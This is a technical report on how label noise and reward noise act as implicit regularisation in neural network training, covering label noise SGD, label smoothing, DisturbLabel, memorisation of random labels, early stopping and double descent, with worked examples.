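# Label noise and reward noise as implicit regularisation in neural network training

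## Label noise, reward noise and implicit regularisation: the terms needed

Label noise is random error in the target values a machine-learning model learns from, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" or a temperature of 21 degrees recorded as 20.4. Reward noise is error in the score a reinforcement learner receives for an action or an answer. Although both usually count as defects, researchers since the 1990s have found conditions under which random error in the training signal leads a neural network to a simpler solution than clean data would, and sometimes to a more accurate one. This is an example of implicit regularisation, in which the training procedure favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, without any term for that preference in the quantity that training minimises.

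### Loss, gradient steps and SGD

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into a prediction. The symbol θ stands for its adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. In supervised learning each training input xᵢ comes with a label yᵢ, the answer the network ought to give, and the loss measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. For numerical labels the usual choice is the squared error, averaged over the n training examples:

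L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ½ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a gradient step goes the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of B examples. The estimate is right on average but varies from batch to batch, more so when B is small. SGD is therefore noisy even when every label is correct, and label noise adds more noise.

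### Overfitting with a correct metric

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but the goal is a low error on inputs the network has never seen, which researchers estimate on a separate test set. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares training error and test error to a student's results on old and new exams. A student who has memorised last year's answers does perfectly on last year's exam but may freeze at a new question. A network overfits when it fits the training data more closely than it fits the process that produced them.

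This can happen even when the metric is correct. Another chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting*, gives an example of six coin tosses that came out 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The rule "always predict 1" is wrong on a third of these tosses, but if the coin is fair, it will be wrong on half of all future tosses. The tosses are recorded accurately and counting errors is the right measure, but training uses only a finite sample, and a rule chosen to fit that sample will look better on it than it is. The more flexible the model, the larger this gap can be.

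That gap is why interfering with a correct signal could help. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed a case in which all labels are correct. Each input has two patches. One carries a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other holds random values unrelated to the class. When the pattern is weak and the inputs have very many dimensions, a two-layer network can fit each label by memorising the random patch and largely ignoring the pattern. Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent then brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero while the network still misclassifies at least 24 per cent of new inputs (guessing would give 50). Once the network has memorised the random patches, the loss is nearly zero and the gradient is too small for it to learn the shared pattern well.

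They remedy this by flipping each label with a small probability, independently at every step. The flips stop the network from becoming ever more certain about individual fingerprints, so the memorised part stays below a fixed level. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish, and the shared pattern keeps growing. The training loss stays well above zero, but the test error approaches zero if the number of dimensions is large compared with the square of the number of examples. The proof covers an idealised dataset, but the same group also found that label flipping helped VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on photographs with added noise. The advantage grew as that noise got stronger.

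### Many exact fits

A network is overparametrised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Many settings of its parameters then fit the data exactly, and together they form the zero-loss set. A simple example is a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 1) and label 1. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The pairs (1, 0), (½, ½) and (5, −4) all have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, ½ and 5.

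Real networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a smooth network with a single output, the zero-loss set, where it exists, is generally a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the weights can move in 950,000 dimensions while the training loss stays at zero. Because the loss is the same everywhere on that surface, something else has to determine where on it training ends.

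Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. Grosse (2022), in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, uses "implicit" for cases where the dynamics of training lead to certain minima rather than others. In the two-weight model, for example, training that starts at (0, 0) stops at (½, ½), because the gradient for the input (1, 1) always has two equal components and so both weights rise together. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that in linear regression generally, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point, although the loss has no distance term. Vardi also notes that neural networks often do well on new data without any explicit penalty, which is why theorists look to the training procedure for the explanation.

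### Flat and sharp solutions

Much of the work on label noise describes the favoured solutions as flat. The one-parameter loss L(w) = ½cw² has its minimum at w = 0, and its second derivative, or curvature, is c. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if c = 1 and by 0.5 if c = 100. The first minimum is called flat and the second sharp. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) gives the intuition that a flat minimum is simpler than a sharp one because it can be written down with less precision, using a few digits rather than many.

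With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. This report measures flatness by the Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is low for a flat solution and high for a sharp one. In the linear model above, the trace is 2 everywhere on the zero-loss set, so flatness cannot distinguish one exact fit from another. The same is roughly true of a large network in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the network behaves like a fixed linear model. Flatness can distinguish exact fits in the feature learning regime, where the weights move far enough to change what the network computes internally.

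The model f(x) = abx, trained on one example whose input and label are both 1, is enough to show the difference. It fits the example exactly when ab = 1, and the trace is then a² + b². The trace has its lowest value, 2, at a = b = 1. It is 4.25 at a = 2, b = ½, and it grows without limit as a increases further and b shrinks to match. All these pairs compute the same function. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that a flat solution is not automatically a better one, because this kind of rescaling can change simple measures of sharpness without changing the predictions.

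### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Suppose now that the label in the product model is noisy. It makes a great difference whether the error changes from step to step.

Label noise SGD is SGD with fresh noise in the labels, meaning noise drawn anew each time training uses an example. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021), each step adds +σ or −σ to the label with equal probability before computing the gradient. No model can fit this noise, because it is redrawn each time. On average, the noise only adds a constant to the loss. For model output f, label y and noise ε, the average of ½(f − y − ε)² is ½(f − y)² + ½σ². Any preference for one exact fit over another must therefore come from the fluctuations around this average.

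In the product model, the preference follows from the update rule. Let δ = η(1 + ε − ab), the learning rate times the current error. One step changes a to a + δb and b to b + δa, which multiplies the difference a² − b² by 1 − δ². With a clean label, δ goes to zero once ab reaches 1, and the difference stops changing. With fresh noise at each step, δ never settles at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking until a and b are equal in size, which is the flattest exact fit. For η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the difference shrinks by at least 0.25 per cent per step on average and halves within about 300 steps. Grosse shows a similar drift on a funnel-shaped loss, where noisy descent moves on average towards the wider part, and moves faster with more noise.

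*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) gave the first proof that label noise has a regularising effect in neural networks. Damian and colleagues express the strength of this effect as λ = ησ²/B, so it increases with a higher learning rate (η), stronger noise (σ) or a smaller batch (B). *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solved a model with several outputs in which SGD ends at the flattest exact fit only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. When the noise is uneven, SGD can end at a very sharp fit.

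Fixed noise is drawn once and stored in the dataset. If the stored label in the product model is 1.3 instead of 1, training runs until ab = 1.3, δ goes to zero, and the drift stops with the model having learned the error. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that large networks can fit thousands of wrong labels, usually after they have fitted the correct ones. A model too small to fit the stored errors is an intermediate case, because its predictions keep missing some labels and the misses continue to disturb SGD. The literature does not always separate these situations. Xu and colleagues, for example, use "label noise" both for noise injected during training and for static errors that the model cannot fit.

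Huang and colleagues draw fresh label flips during training, but unlike additive noise, random flipping in a classifier changes the average loss. The average becomes the loss used in label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces a hard label such as "certainly a cat" with a softer one such as "90 per cent cat". Part of the benefit may therefore come from the changed objective rather than from the fluctuation.

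### Random error and systematic error

An error is random, in the sense used here, if its chance does not depend on the particular input or answer, given the true label or reward. Annotators who mistake one dog in ten for a cat, and one cat in fifty for a dog, still make random errors as long as all dogs run the same risk. A systematic error is tied to some property of the input or the answer, such as a dark photograph or a long reply. The two distinctions cut across each other:

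| | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh noise** | A teacher marks the same essay again each week, and the mark moves up or down a point by chance | A teacher marks the same essay again each week and, more often than not, adds a point for neat handwriting |
| **Fixed noise** | An annotator's finger slips once, and a dog stays in the dataset as "cat" | A rater who always prefers longer answers compares each pair once, and the verdicts stay in the dataset |

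Averaging many marks cancels out a teacher's random errors, but not a bias towards neat handwriting. The same is true of rewards. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random fifth of all answers, correct answers still pass 80 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent, so correct answers earn more reward on average. But if a checker passes every answer that has a confident last sentence, wrong answers of that kind get a perfect score, and a learner that tries enough variants will find them.

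Selecting for high scores can fail even when the errors in them are random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, treats a score as the true value plus an independent error. Strong selection then succeeds if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, but fails if they are sufficiently more common, because in that case the top scores mostly reflect error. A reviewer of the post found the independence assumption implausible because real proxies behave differently in different domains. That objection matters for much of the theory of noisy rewards, which often assumes random error to keep the mathematics tractable.

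### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an action or an answer and receives a score, called the reward. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, without a label that gives the correct behaviour.

A reward model is a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward because having people check every answer carefully would cost too much, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains.

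An automatic checker is a program or model that evaluates each answer, for instance by running code or comparing a final number with the known solution. Its output, often just pass or fail, is the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Results about label noise do not automatically apply to reward noise. In supervised learning, the examples exist before training starts, and an error in one label does not make that example appear more often. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers determine what is scored next, so an answer that is rewarded too highly becomes more frequent. Reward models involve both kinds of noise, because they learn from stored human comparisons, which are labels, and any mistakes they learn become errors in the reward. For both labels and rewards, the question is when noise improves what a model learns and when it harms it.

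## 1995–2018: noise added on purpose to inputs and labels

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that adding small random noise to the training inputs could help a neural network perform better on new data. Bishop (1995) explained why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. On average, such noise adds a term to the loss that penalises steep functions. The same calculation gives no penalty for noise in numerical labels, but several groups later reported that random label errors also improved their networks.

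### Noise on the inputs

In the procedure that Bishop analysed, each input receives a fresh random disturbance whenever training uses it, while the label stays as it was. Take a network with a single input x, and let the disturbance ξ have mean zero and a small variance s². A Taylor expansion approximates the disturbed output from the value, slope and curvature of f at the original input:

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ ξ² f″(x)

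Now put this into the squared loss ½(f(x + ξ) − y)² and average over ξ. Terms with a single ξ vanish, ξ² averages to s², and higher powers are negligible if the noise is small:

average loss ≈ ½(f − y)² + ½s² f′(x)² + ½s² (f − y) f″(x)

Bishop showed that the last term drops out. With plenty of data, a flexible network at its best fit predicts the average label for each input, up to a correction of order s², so f − y averages to roughly zero. The remaining term, ½s² f′(x)², is large wherever a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, so training with input noise favours smooth functions. This type of penalty is called Tikhonov regularisation.

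For the linear model f(x) = wx, adding zero-mean noise with standard deviation s to the input makes the average loss exactly ½(wx − y)² + ½s²w², which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. With s = 0.1, the penalty is 0.045 for a weight of 3 and 0.005 for a weight of 1.

Bishop concluded from this that one can leave out the noise and minimise the penalised loss directly, because the whole effect of small noise shows up in the average. It remained unclear how small the noise must be. The 1997 paper *Noise Injection* used the mathematics of heat diffusion to study where the Taylor approximation applies, and warned that the fluctuations around the average are hard to control.

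### Noise on numerical labels

Fresh noise on numerical labels only adds the constant ½σ² to the average squared loss, whatever the weights are, because it never passes through the network. Input noise does pass through the network, which multiplies it by the slope f′(x), so training can reduce the loss it adds by making the network smoother.

*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) concludes that weak noise on the network's output changes the objective only by a constant: "Hence, it cannot improve generalization." Under squared loss, output noise is equivalent to label noise. An's simulations on one regression and one classification problem agreed. Input noise helped on both, weight noise helped only on classification, and other kinds of noise had practically no effect.

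The word "hence" assumes that the average objective alone decides where training ends, which is not so in a network with many exact fits. With noise ε in the label, the gradient for one example is

(f − y − ε) ∇f = (f − y) ∇f − ε ∇f

where ∇f measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. The term −ε∇f averages to zero, but its typical size depends on ∇f, and ∇f can differ from one exact fit to another. These uneven fluctuations cause the drift seen in the product model. In linear regression ∇f is just the input x, the same for all weights, and HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, note that the effect would not appear there.

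An's simulations do not rule out such a drift. In the product model f(x) = abx, the noise shrinks the imbalance between the weights by a fraction of only about η²σ² per step, so little drift would appear in a short run with weak noise.

### Label smoothing as the average of random flips

Classification labels are different, because a flip from "dog" to "cat" is not an error with mean zero. A classifier with K classes computes a score zₖ, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities pₖ that add up to 1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

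Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, pointed out that no finite logits minimise this loss. Training keeps raising the correct logit above the rest even when the classification is already right, which can lead to overfitting and makes the network slower to adapt. Their remedy, label smoothing, moves a share α of the label's weight to a uniform distribution over all classes:

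q′ₖ = (1 − α) qₖ + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Szegedy and colleagues used α = 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported an improvement of about 0.2 percentage points. In their table of successive changes, the share of images for which the top prediction was wrong fell from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent.

Label smoothing was introduced as an estimate of the average effect of random changes to the labels. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is pₖ − qₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and qₖ is its label, so the gradient is linear in the label. Suppose that at each step, with probability α, the label is replaced with a class drawn uniformly from all K. The average label is then the smoothed label q′, and the average gradient is pₖ − q′ₖ, the same as under smoothing.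 Backpropagation from the logits to the weights does not involve the label, so the equality holds for every weight in the network. Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, write that "label smoothing is label noise applied in expectation".

Smoothed labels and random flips still differ in single steps. Suppose the ten-class network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. With smoothed labels, the gradient for this example is zero, so the example no longer moves the weights. With random flips, the gradient on the correct logit is −0.09 in the 91 per cent of steps when the label is right, and +0.91 in the other 9 per cent. These gradients cancel on average, but they still move the weights at each step.

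Flipping labels therefore changes the average loss, so that each example has a finite target, and adds fluctuations around that average. Label smoothing changes the average loss in the same way but without the fluctuations. Zero-mean noise on numerical labels adds only the fluctuations.

| Technique | Average loss | Fluctuation from step to step |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise on inputs | Ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep slopes | Yes |
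| Zero-mean noise on numerical labels | Ordinary loss plus a constant | Yes |
| Random label flips | Smoothed loss | Yes |
| Label smoothing | Smoothed loss | No additional fluctuation |

Label smoothing is explicit regularisation, as this report uses the term. Szegedy and colleagues show that the smoothed loss equals (1 − α) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus α times a penalty on predictions that differ from uniform.

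### DisturbLabel

In *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016), each example in a training batch has a probability α of receiving a label drawn uniformly from all classes. The draw is repeated at every training step, so an example has its correct label in most steps. The table gives the paper's test errors in per cent for LeNet, a small image-recognition network. Dropout, the comparison method, switches off random units inside the network during training.

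| Dataset | No regularisation | Dropout | DisturbLabel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.93 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.61 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 22.50 | 19.42 | 20.26 | 19.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 56.72 | 49.08 | 51.83 | 48.72 |

The flips helped most when data were scarce. With only 600 training digits, they cut the test error from 10.92 to 6.38 per cent. At a noise rate of α = 50 per cent, training was slower and accuracy lower than at 10 or 20 per cent. On ImageNet, the error of a larger network fell only from 43.1 to 42.8 per cent. Xie and colleagues also reduced the dropout rate in that run, which may account for some of the improvement.

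Xie and colleagues also compared flips with fixed soft labels that had the same average. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the soft labels gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary labels, while the flips clearly improved it. This was early evidence that the fluctuations themselves matter, but it came from one small network and does not fit easily with the gain that Szegedy and colleagues found with smoothing alone. Xie and colleagues explained the benefit as an implicit average over many networks, each trained on a different set of labels. That explanation does not predict which of the solutions that fit the training data exactly training would tend to reach.

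Kim, Lukashonak and colleagues later retested the method in *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization* (2021) and found smaller gains. They ran each experiment five times and tuned the flip rate for each dataset. With ResNet-18, a more modern network, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.15 to 7.99 per cent, well within the spread of about 0.4 points between runs. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 30.6 to 28.0 per cent, a clear improvement. With LeNet on CIFAR-100 the gain was about one point, compared with the five that Xie and colleagues had reported. However, Xie and colleagues restricted the flips on that dataset to ten candidate classes, while Kim and colleagues drew from all hundred.

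### Label smoothing in large-batch training

Splitting a large batch among many processors speeds up training but averages away much of the noise in SGD. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With batches of more than 16,384 images, they could not reach their target error of 25 per cent within the training budget. Label smoothing let them reach it. It lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones.

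They had earlier tried a stronger penalty on large weights and Gaussian noise added to the gradient, without success. They considered the result consistent with the idea that small-batch noise acts as a regulariser and that other forms of regularisation can replace it. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, however, smoothing generally helped at all batch sizes, perhaps because networks overfit these small datasets regardless of batch size.

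Since smoothing involves no randomness, this experiment shows that changing the loss can make up for lost noise. It did not test random labels, although later work on label noise cites it as if it had. HaoChen and colleagues write "label noise (label smoothing)" and cite the result as evidence that label perturbation beats Gaussian noise. They also ran their own experiments with random labels to make that comparison. Damian and colleagues cite the result as a use of label noise in large-batch training. Cornacchia and colleagues flip labels at random in their MNIST experiments, switch to smoothing for CIFAR-10 and treat the outcomes as one phenomenon, although they observe that flipping leaves fewer units active than smoothing does.

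Damian and colleagues separated the effect of the smoothed loss from that of the label noise in their experiments. They first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with smoothing of 0.2 and no random flips, using the whole dataset at every step, and reached a test accuracy of 76 per cent. Then they switched to random flips with the same average loss and to batches of 256. The smoothed loss was in place from the start, so it cannot account for any later improvement, but the smaller batches could, because they add ordinary SGD noise. Their other starting point, a network that had memorised random labels, controls for this. They trained it for 1,000 passes over the correct data with smoothing and batches of 256, and its test accuracy rose no higher than 48 per cent before the flips began.

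### Label smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Label smoothing remains a standard tool, and researchers still develop variants. One variant, *SmoothOperator* (2026), adjusts the amount of smoothing for each example in open-set recognition, where a classifier must also detect inputs from classes absent from its training data.

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) gave a theoretical explanation of the deterministic effect of label smoothing in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, which studies linear classifiers. Without smoothing, the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as its logit grows. With smoothing, the loss has a minimum at a finite logit, about 2.9 for two classes and α = 0.1. Training therefore gathers the logits of all examples as tightly as possible around that value, which changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. In one version of their model, this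 change halves the critical number of training examples. So smoothing can improve accuracy without any randomness, contrary to what Xie and colleagues inferred from their soft-label test.

The main criticisms of label smoothing concern its effect on a network's confidence. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found across many large tasks that smoothing makes it harder to use low confidence to identify a network's mistakes. Smoothing suppresses the highest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. *MaxSup* (2025) traces a related fault to the smoothing formula, which adds α times the gap between the correct logit and the average logit to the loss. If the network prefers a wrong class, this term pushes the correct logit down even though it is already too low. The proposed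 replacement penalises the largest logit instead, whichever class it belongs to, and gave higher accuracy on ImageNet.

Label smoothing has had mixed results in language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which smoothing failed to improve how well large language models generalise. It is more often used in these models to improve calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions worsened calibration in every language examined, and uses smoothing to reduce the overconfidence. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can work but is less effective in models with very large vocabularies. The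 size of such a model's internal layers limits how concentrated its predictions can become, so there is little overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

The amount of smoothing also matters. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) studied an older language model trained on noisy labels to judge sentence difficulty. Smoothing worked best at α = 0.1. Without smoothing, the model was overconfident, and values of 0.15 or more made its predictions worse.

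## 2017 onwards: networks memorise labels that stay wrong

In the DisturbLabel experiments, a photograph with a wrong label in one training step usually had its correct label back in the next. In most real datasets a wrong label stays wrong, and experiments beginning in late 2016 showed that large networks can memorise these fixed errors individually. The damage depends on the share of wrong labels, whether the errors are random, the size of the model and the dataset, and when training stops.

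### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with random classes. They kept the same random labels throughout training and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on these labels. Its test accuracy was 9.8 per cent, chance level for ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network also reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.8 per cent. Training accuracy alone was therefore no evidence that a network had learned anything about the photographs.

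The network could memorise the labels only because each image kept the same label on every pass through the data. It began to fit them after several passes.

On ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Explicit regularisation, using dropout and a penalty on large weights, lowered that only to 91.2 per cent. With the weight penalty on, however, an older network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any chosen outputs on n different d-dimensional inputs. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights.

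In further runs they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent. A network can evidently learn the pattern that remains in the labels and also memorise the exceptions. Researchers are still discussing, for instance in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), why the same network does well on new data when its training labels are correct.

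### Correct labels in a small minority

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached a much more optimistic result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. The table shows the highest noise level on each dataset.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
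| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

The MNIST figure is plausible because the correct label is still the most common one. Of 101 labels for images of the digit 3, one is deliberately correct and about ten of the random ones are correct by chance. That gives about 11 labels for "3" and about 10 for each other digit.

The design also made memorisation difficult. Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images for the noisy examples, so an image could appear many times with contradictory labels, which no network can fit all at once. This made the noise more like fresh noise than like the fixed labels of Zhang and colleagues. In a smaller test on MNIST, with 2,500 correct labels, accuracy was essentially the same when the noisy labels went to other images, so the repetition does not explain the whole result.

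Their own explanation is that, within a batch, the gradients from random labels point in many directions and largely cancel, while the gradients from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make training more robust. As the batch size goes to infinity, the loss becomes the smoothed loss of the previous section. When they trained a network directly on that loss, it lost no accuracy as the simulated noise increased.

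Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. For the same number of examples, correct labels always gave higher accuracy than noisy ones.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves how much uniform label noise a classifier can tolerate. If a label is wrong with probability p, and all K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely, the correct class remains the most common as long as p < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the share of wrong labels can be anything below 90 per cent. The theorem covers classifiers that come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions as the data grow, and it gives no guarantee for a network that memorises a dataset of ordinary size.

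### Why networks usually fit correct labels first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 to 80 per cent random labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell. Over the same period, the learned function became more complicated, meaning that a tiny change to the input altered the prediction for more and more images.

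The gradient explains this order. Suppose a classifier for dogs and cats trains on 100 photographs of dogs, 20 of which are labelled "cat". All the photographs share some dog-like pattern, and each also has details found in no other, such as a stain on a carpet. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the network gives every photograph the same probability of "dog", the pulls on the shared pattern are as follows.

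| Predicted probability of "dog" | Pull from each correct label | Pull from each wrong label | Net pull towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 24 − 14 = 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 − 16 = 0 |

At first, the 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones, and the network quickly learns the pattern the photographs share. It learns the details unique to each photograph slowly, because only that photograph contributes to learning them. When the predicted probability of "dog" reaches 0.8, the network classifies every dog photograph as a dog, including the 20 with the wrong label. The effects of the correct and wrong labels on the shared pattern now cancel out, but each wrongly labelled photograph still drives the learning of its own details four times as strongly as a correctly labelled one. Further training therefore mainly teaches the network the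 20 wrong labels.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two stages occur in a linear classifier, so they require neither depth nor feature learning. The inputs form two clouds around opposite points, and some of the labels are chosen at random. If the clouds are tight and there are slightly fewer dimensions than examples, gradient descent first gets better at predicting the true labels of the wrongly labelled examples, but eventually memorises every wrong label.

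Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, described the difference as one of speed. Let r be the list of current errors, label minus prediction, over all training examples, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of each prediction with respect to each weight. As long as the weights stay close to their starting point, one gradient step changes the errors to approximately

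r ← (I − ηJJᵀ) r

Error along a direction in which J has singular value s is multiplied by 1 − ηs² at each step. Ten steps remove 99.9 per cent of it if ηs² is 0.5, but only 5 per cent if ηs² is 0.005. Li and colleagues proved that when inputs form well-separated clusters, the error in fitting the true labels lies along directions with large singular values, while the label noise lies along directions with small ones. In a real network on 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, they found only 10 to 20 singular values larger than a tenth of the largest.

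### Early stopping and its limits

Stopping training at the right moment can therefore give a network that has learned the pattern without fitting the wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST after randomising half of the labels. After a few passes through the data, its predictions on the training images agreed almost perfectly with the true labels, even where the training label was wrong. After 200 passes, it had fitted nearly all the training labels, and its test accuracy had dropped.

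Their theorem guarantees less than the experiment suggests. It allows up to a fraction δ/8 of the labels in every cluster to be wrong, where δ is the smallest gap between the numbers that represent the classes, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a quarter of the labels for two classes at the ends of the scale, but less than 3 per cent for ten evenly spaced classes. A companion result explains why memorisation takes so long. For the network to give different labels to two inputs a small distance ε apart, its weights must move a distance of order δ/ε from their starting point.

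Practitioners usually choose the stopping point by watching accuracy on validation data. Random errors in the validation labels are tolerable. With two classes and 10 per cent of the labels flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent scores 86 per cent on average and one with 90 per cent scores 82, so the better model still scores higher.

A drawback of stopping early is that the network also fails to learn unusual but correctly labelled examples, which, like noisy ones, share few gradient directions with the rest. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) groups both kinds as cases that a network cannot learn effectively early in training.

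Early-learning regularisation, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, tries to avoid this by letting training continue. For each example it builds a target t from the network's own earlier predictions, and adds the following term to the loss, where p is the current prediction and λ here sets the weight of the term:

λ log(1 − Σ pₖtₖ)

The extra term falls as the prediction moves towards the target. At the point where training would start to memorise, a dog photograph might have a predicted probability of 0.8 for "dog" and a target of 0.9. With λ = 1, the term then pulls the prediction towards "dog" with a strength of 0.49. This increases a correct label's pull towards "dog" from 0.2 to 0.69 and reduces a wrong label's pull away from "dog" from 0.8 to 0.31. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of labels flipped, a ResNet-34 network memorised the errors under ordinary training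 but not with the extra term.

Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones, however. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113, with some of the training answers made random. At the start of training, accuracy on the wrong answers rose faster than accuracy on the correct ones, and the same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. They attribute this to training on the whole dataset at every step, where a wrong label can produce a stronger gradient than a correct one. That cannot be the full explanation, because the theorem of Li and colleagues also assumes whole-dataset steps. Whatever the cause, the results mean that a network's early predictions cannot be assumed clean without checking.

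### Double descent

The main experiment in *Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, varies the width of a ResNet18 network (standard width 64) on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent wrong labels. As the network gets wider, test error falls, rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit all its training labels. Without added label noise, the peak is much smaller and easy to miss. According to *Reproducing deep double descent*, a blog post on a replication, the original noise levels ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, and the noise was fixed because every altered copy of an image kept the same label.

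Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold effectively only one setting of the weights fits the data, and that making the model fit wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A linear model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the true answer is always 1 and the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), but the second label is wrongly recorded as 1.2. The only weights that fit both labels are −1 and 2, and they predict 3 for the new input (1, 2).

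| Model | Fits both labels? | Prediction for the new input |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, on the first feature | No | 1.10 |
| Two weights | Yes, in exactly one way | 3.00 |
| Four weights, with a private feature for each training example | Yes, in many ways | 1.32 |

With one weight, the model averages the two labels. With two weights, it fits a difference of 0.2 between the labels over a difference of 0.1 between the inputs, and it extends that steep slope to the new input. With four weights, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weight norm, which puts much of the error into the private features. These features are zero for any new input, so the error affects its prediction less.

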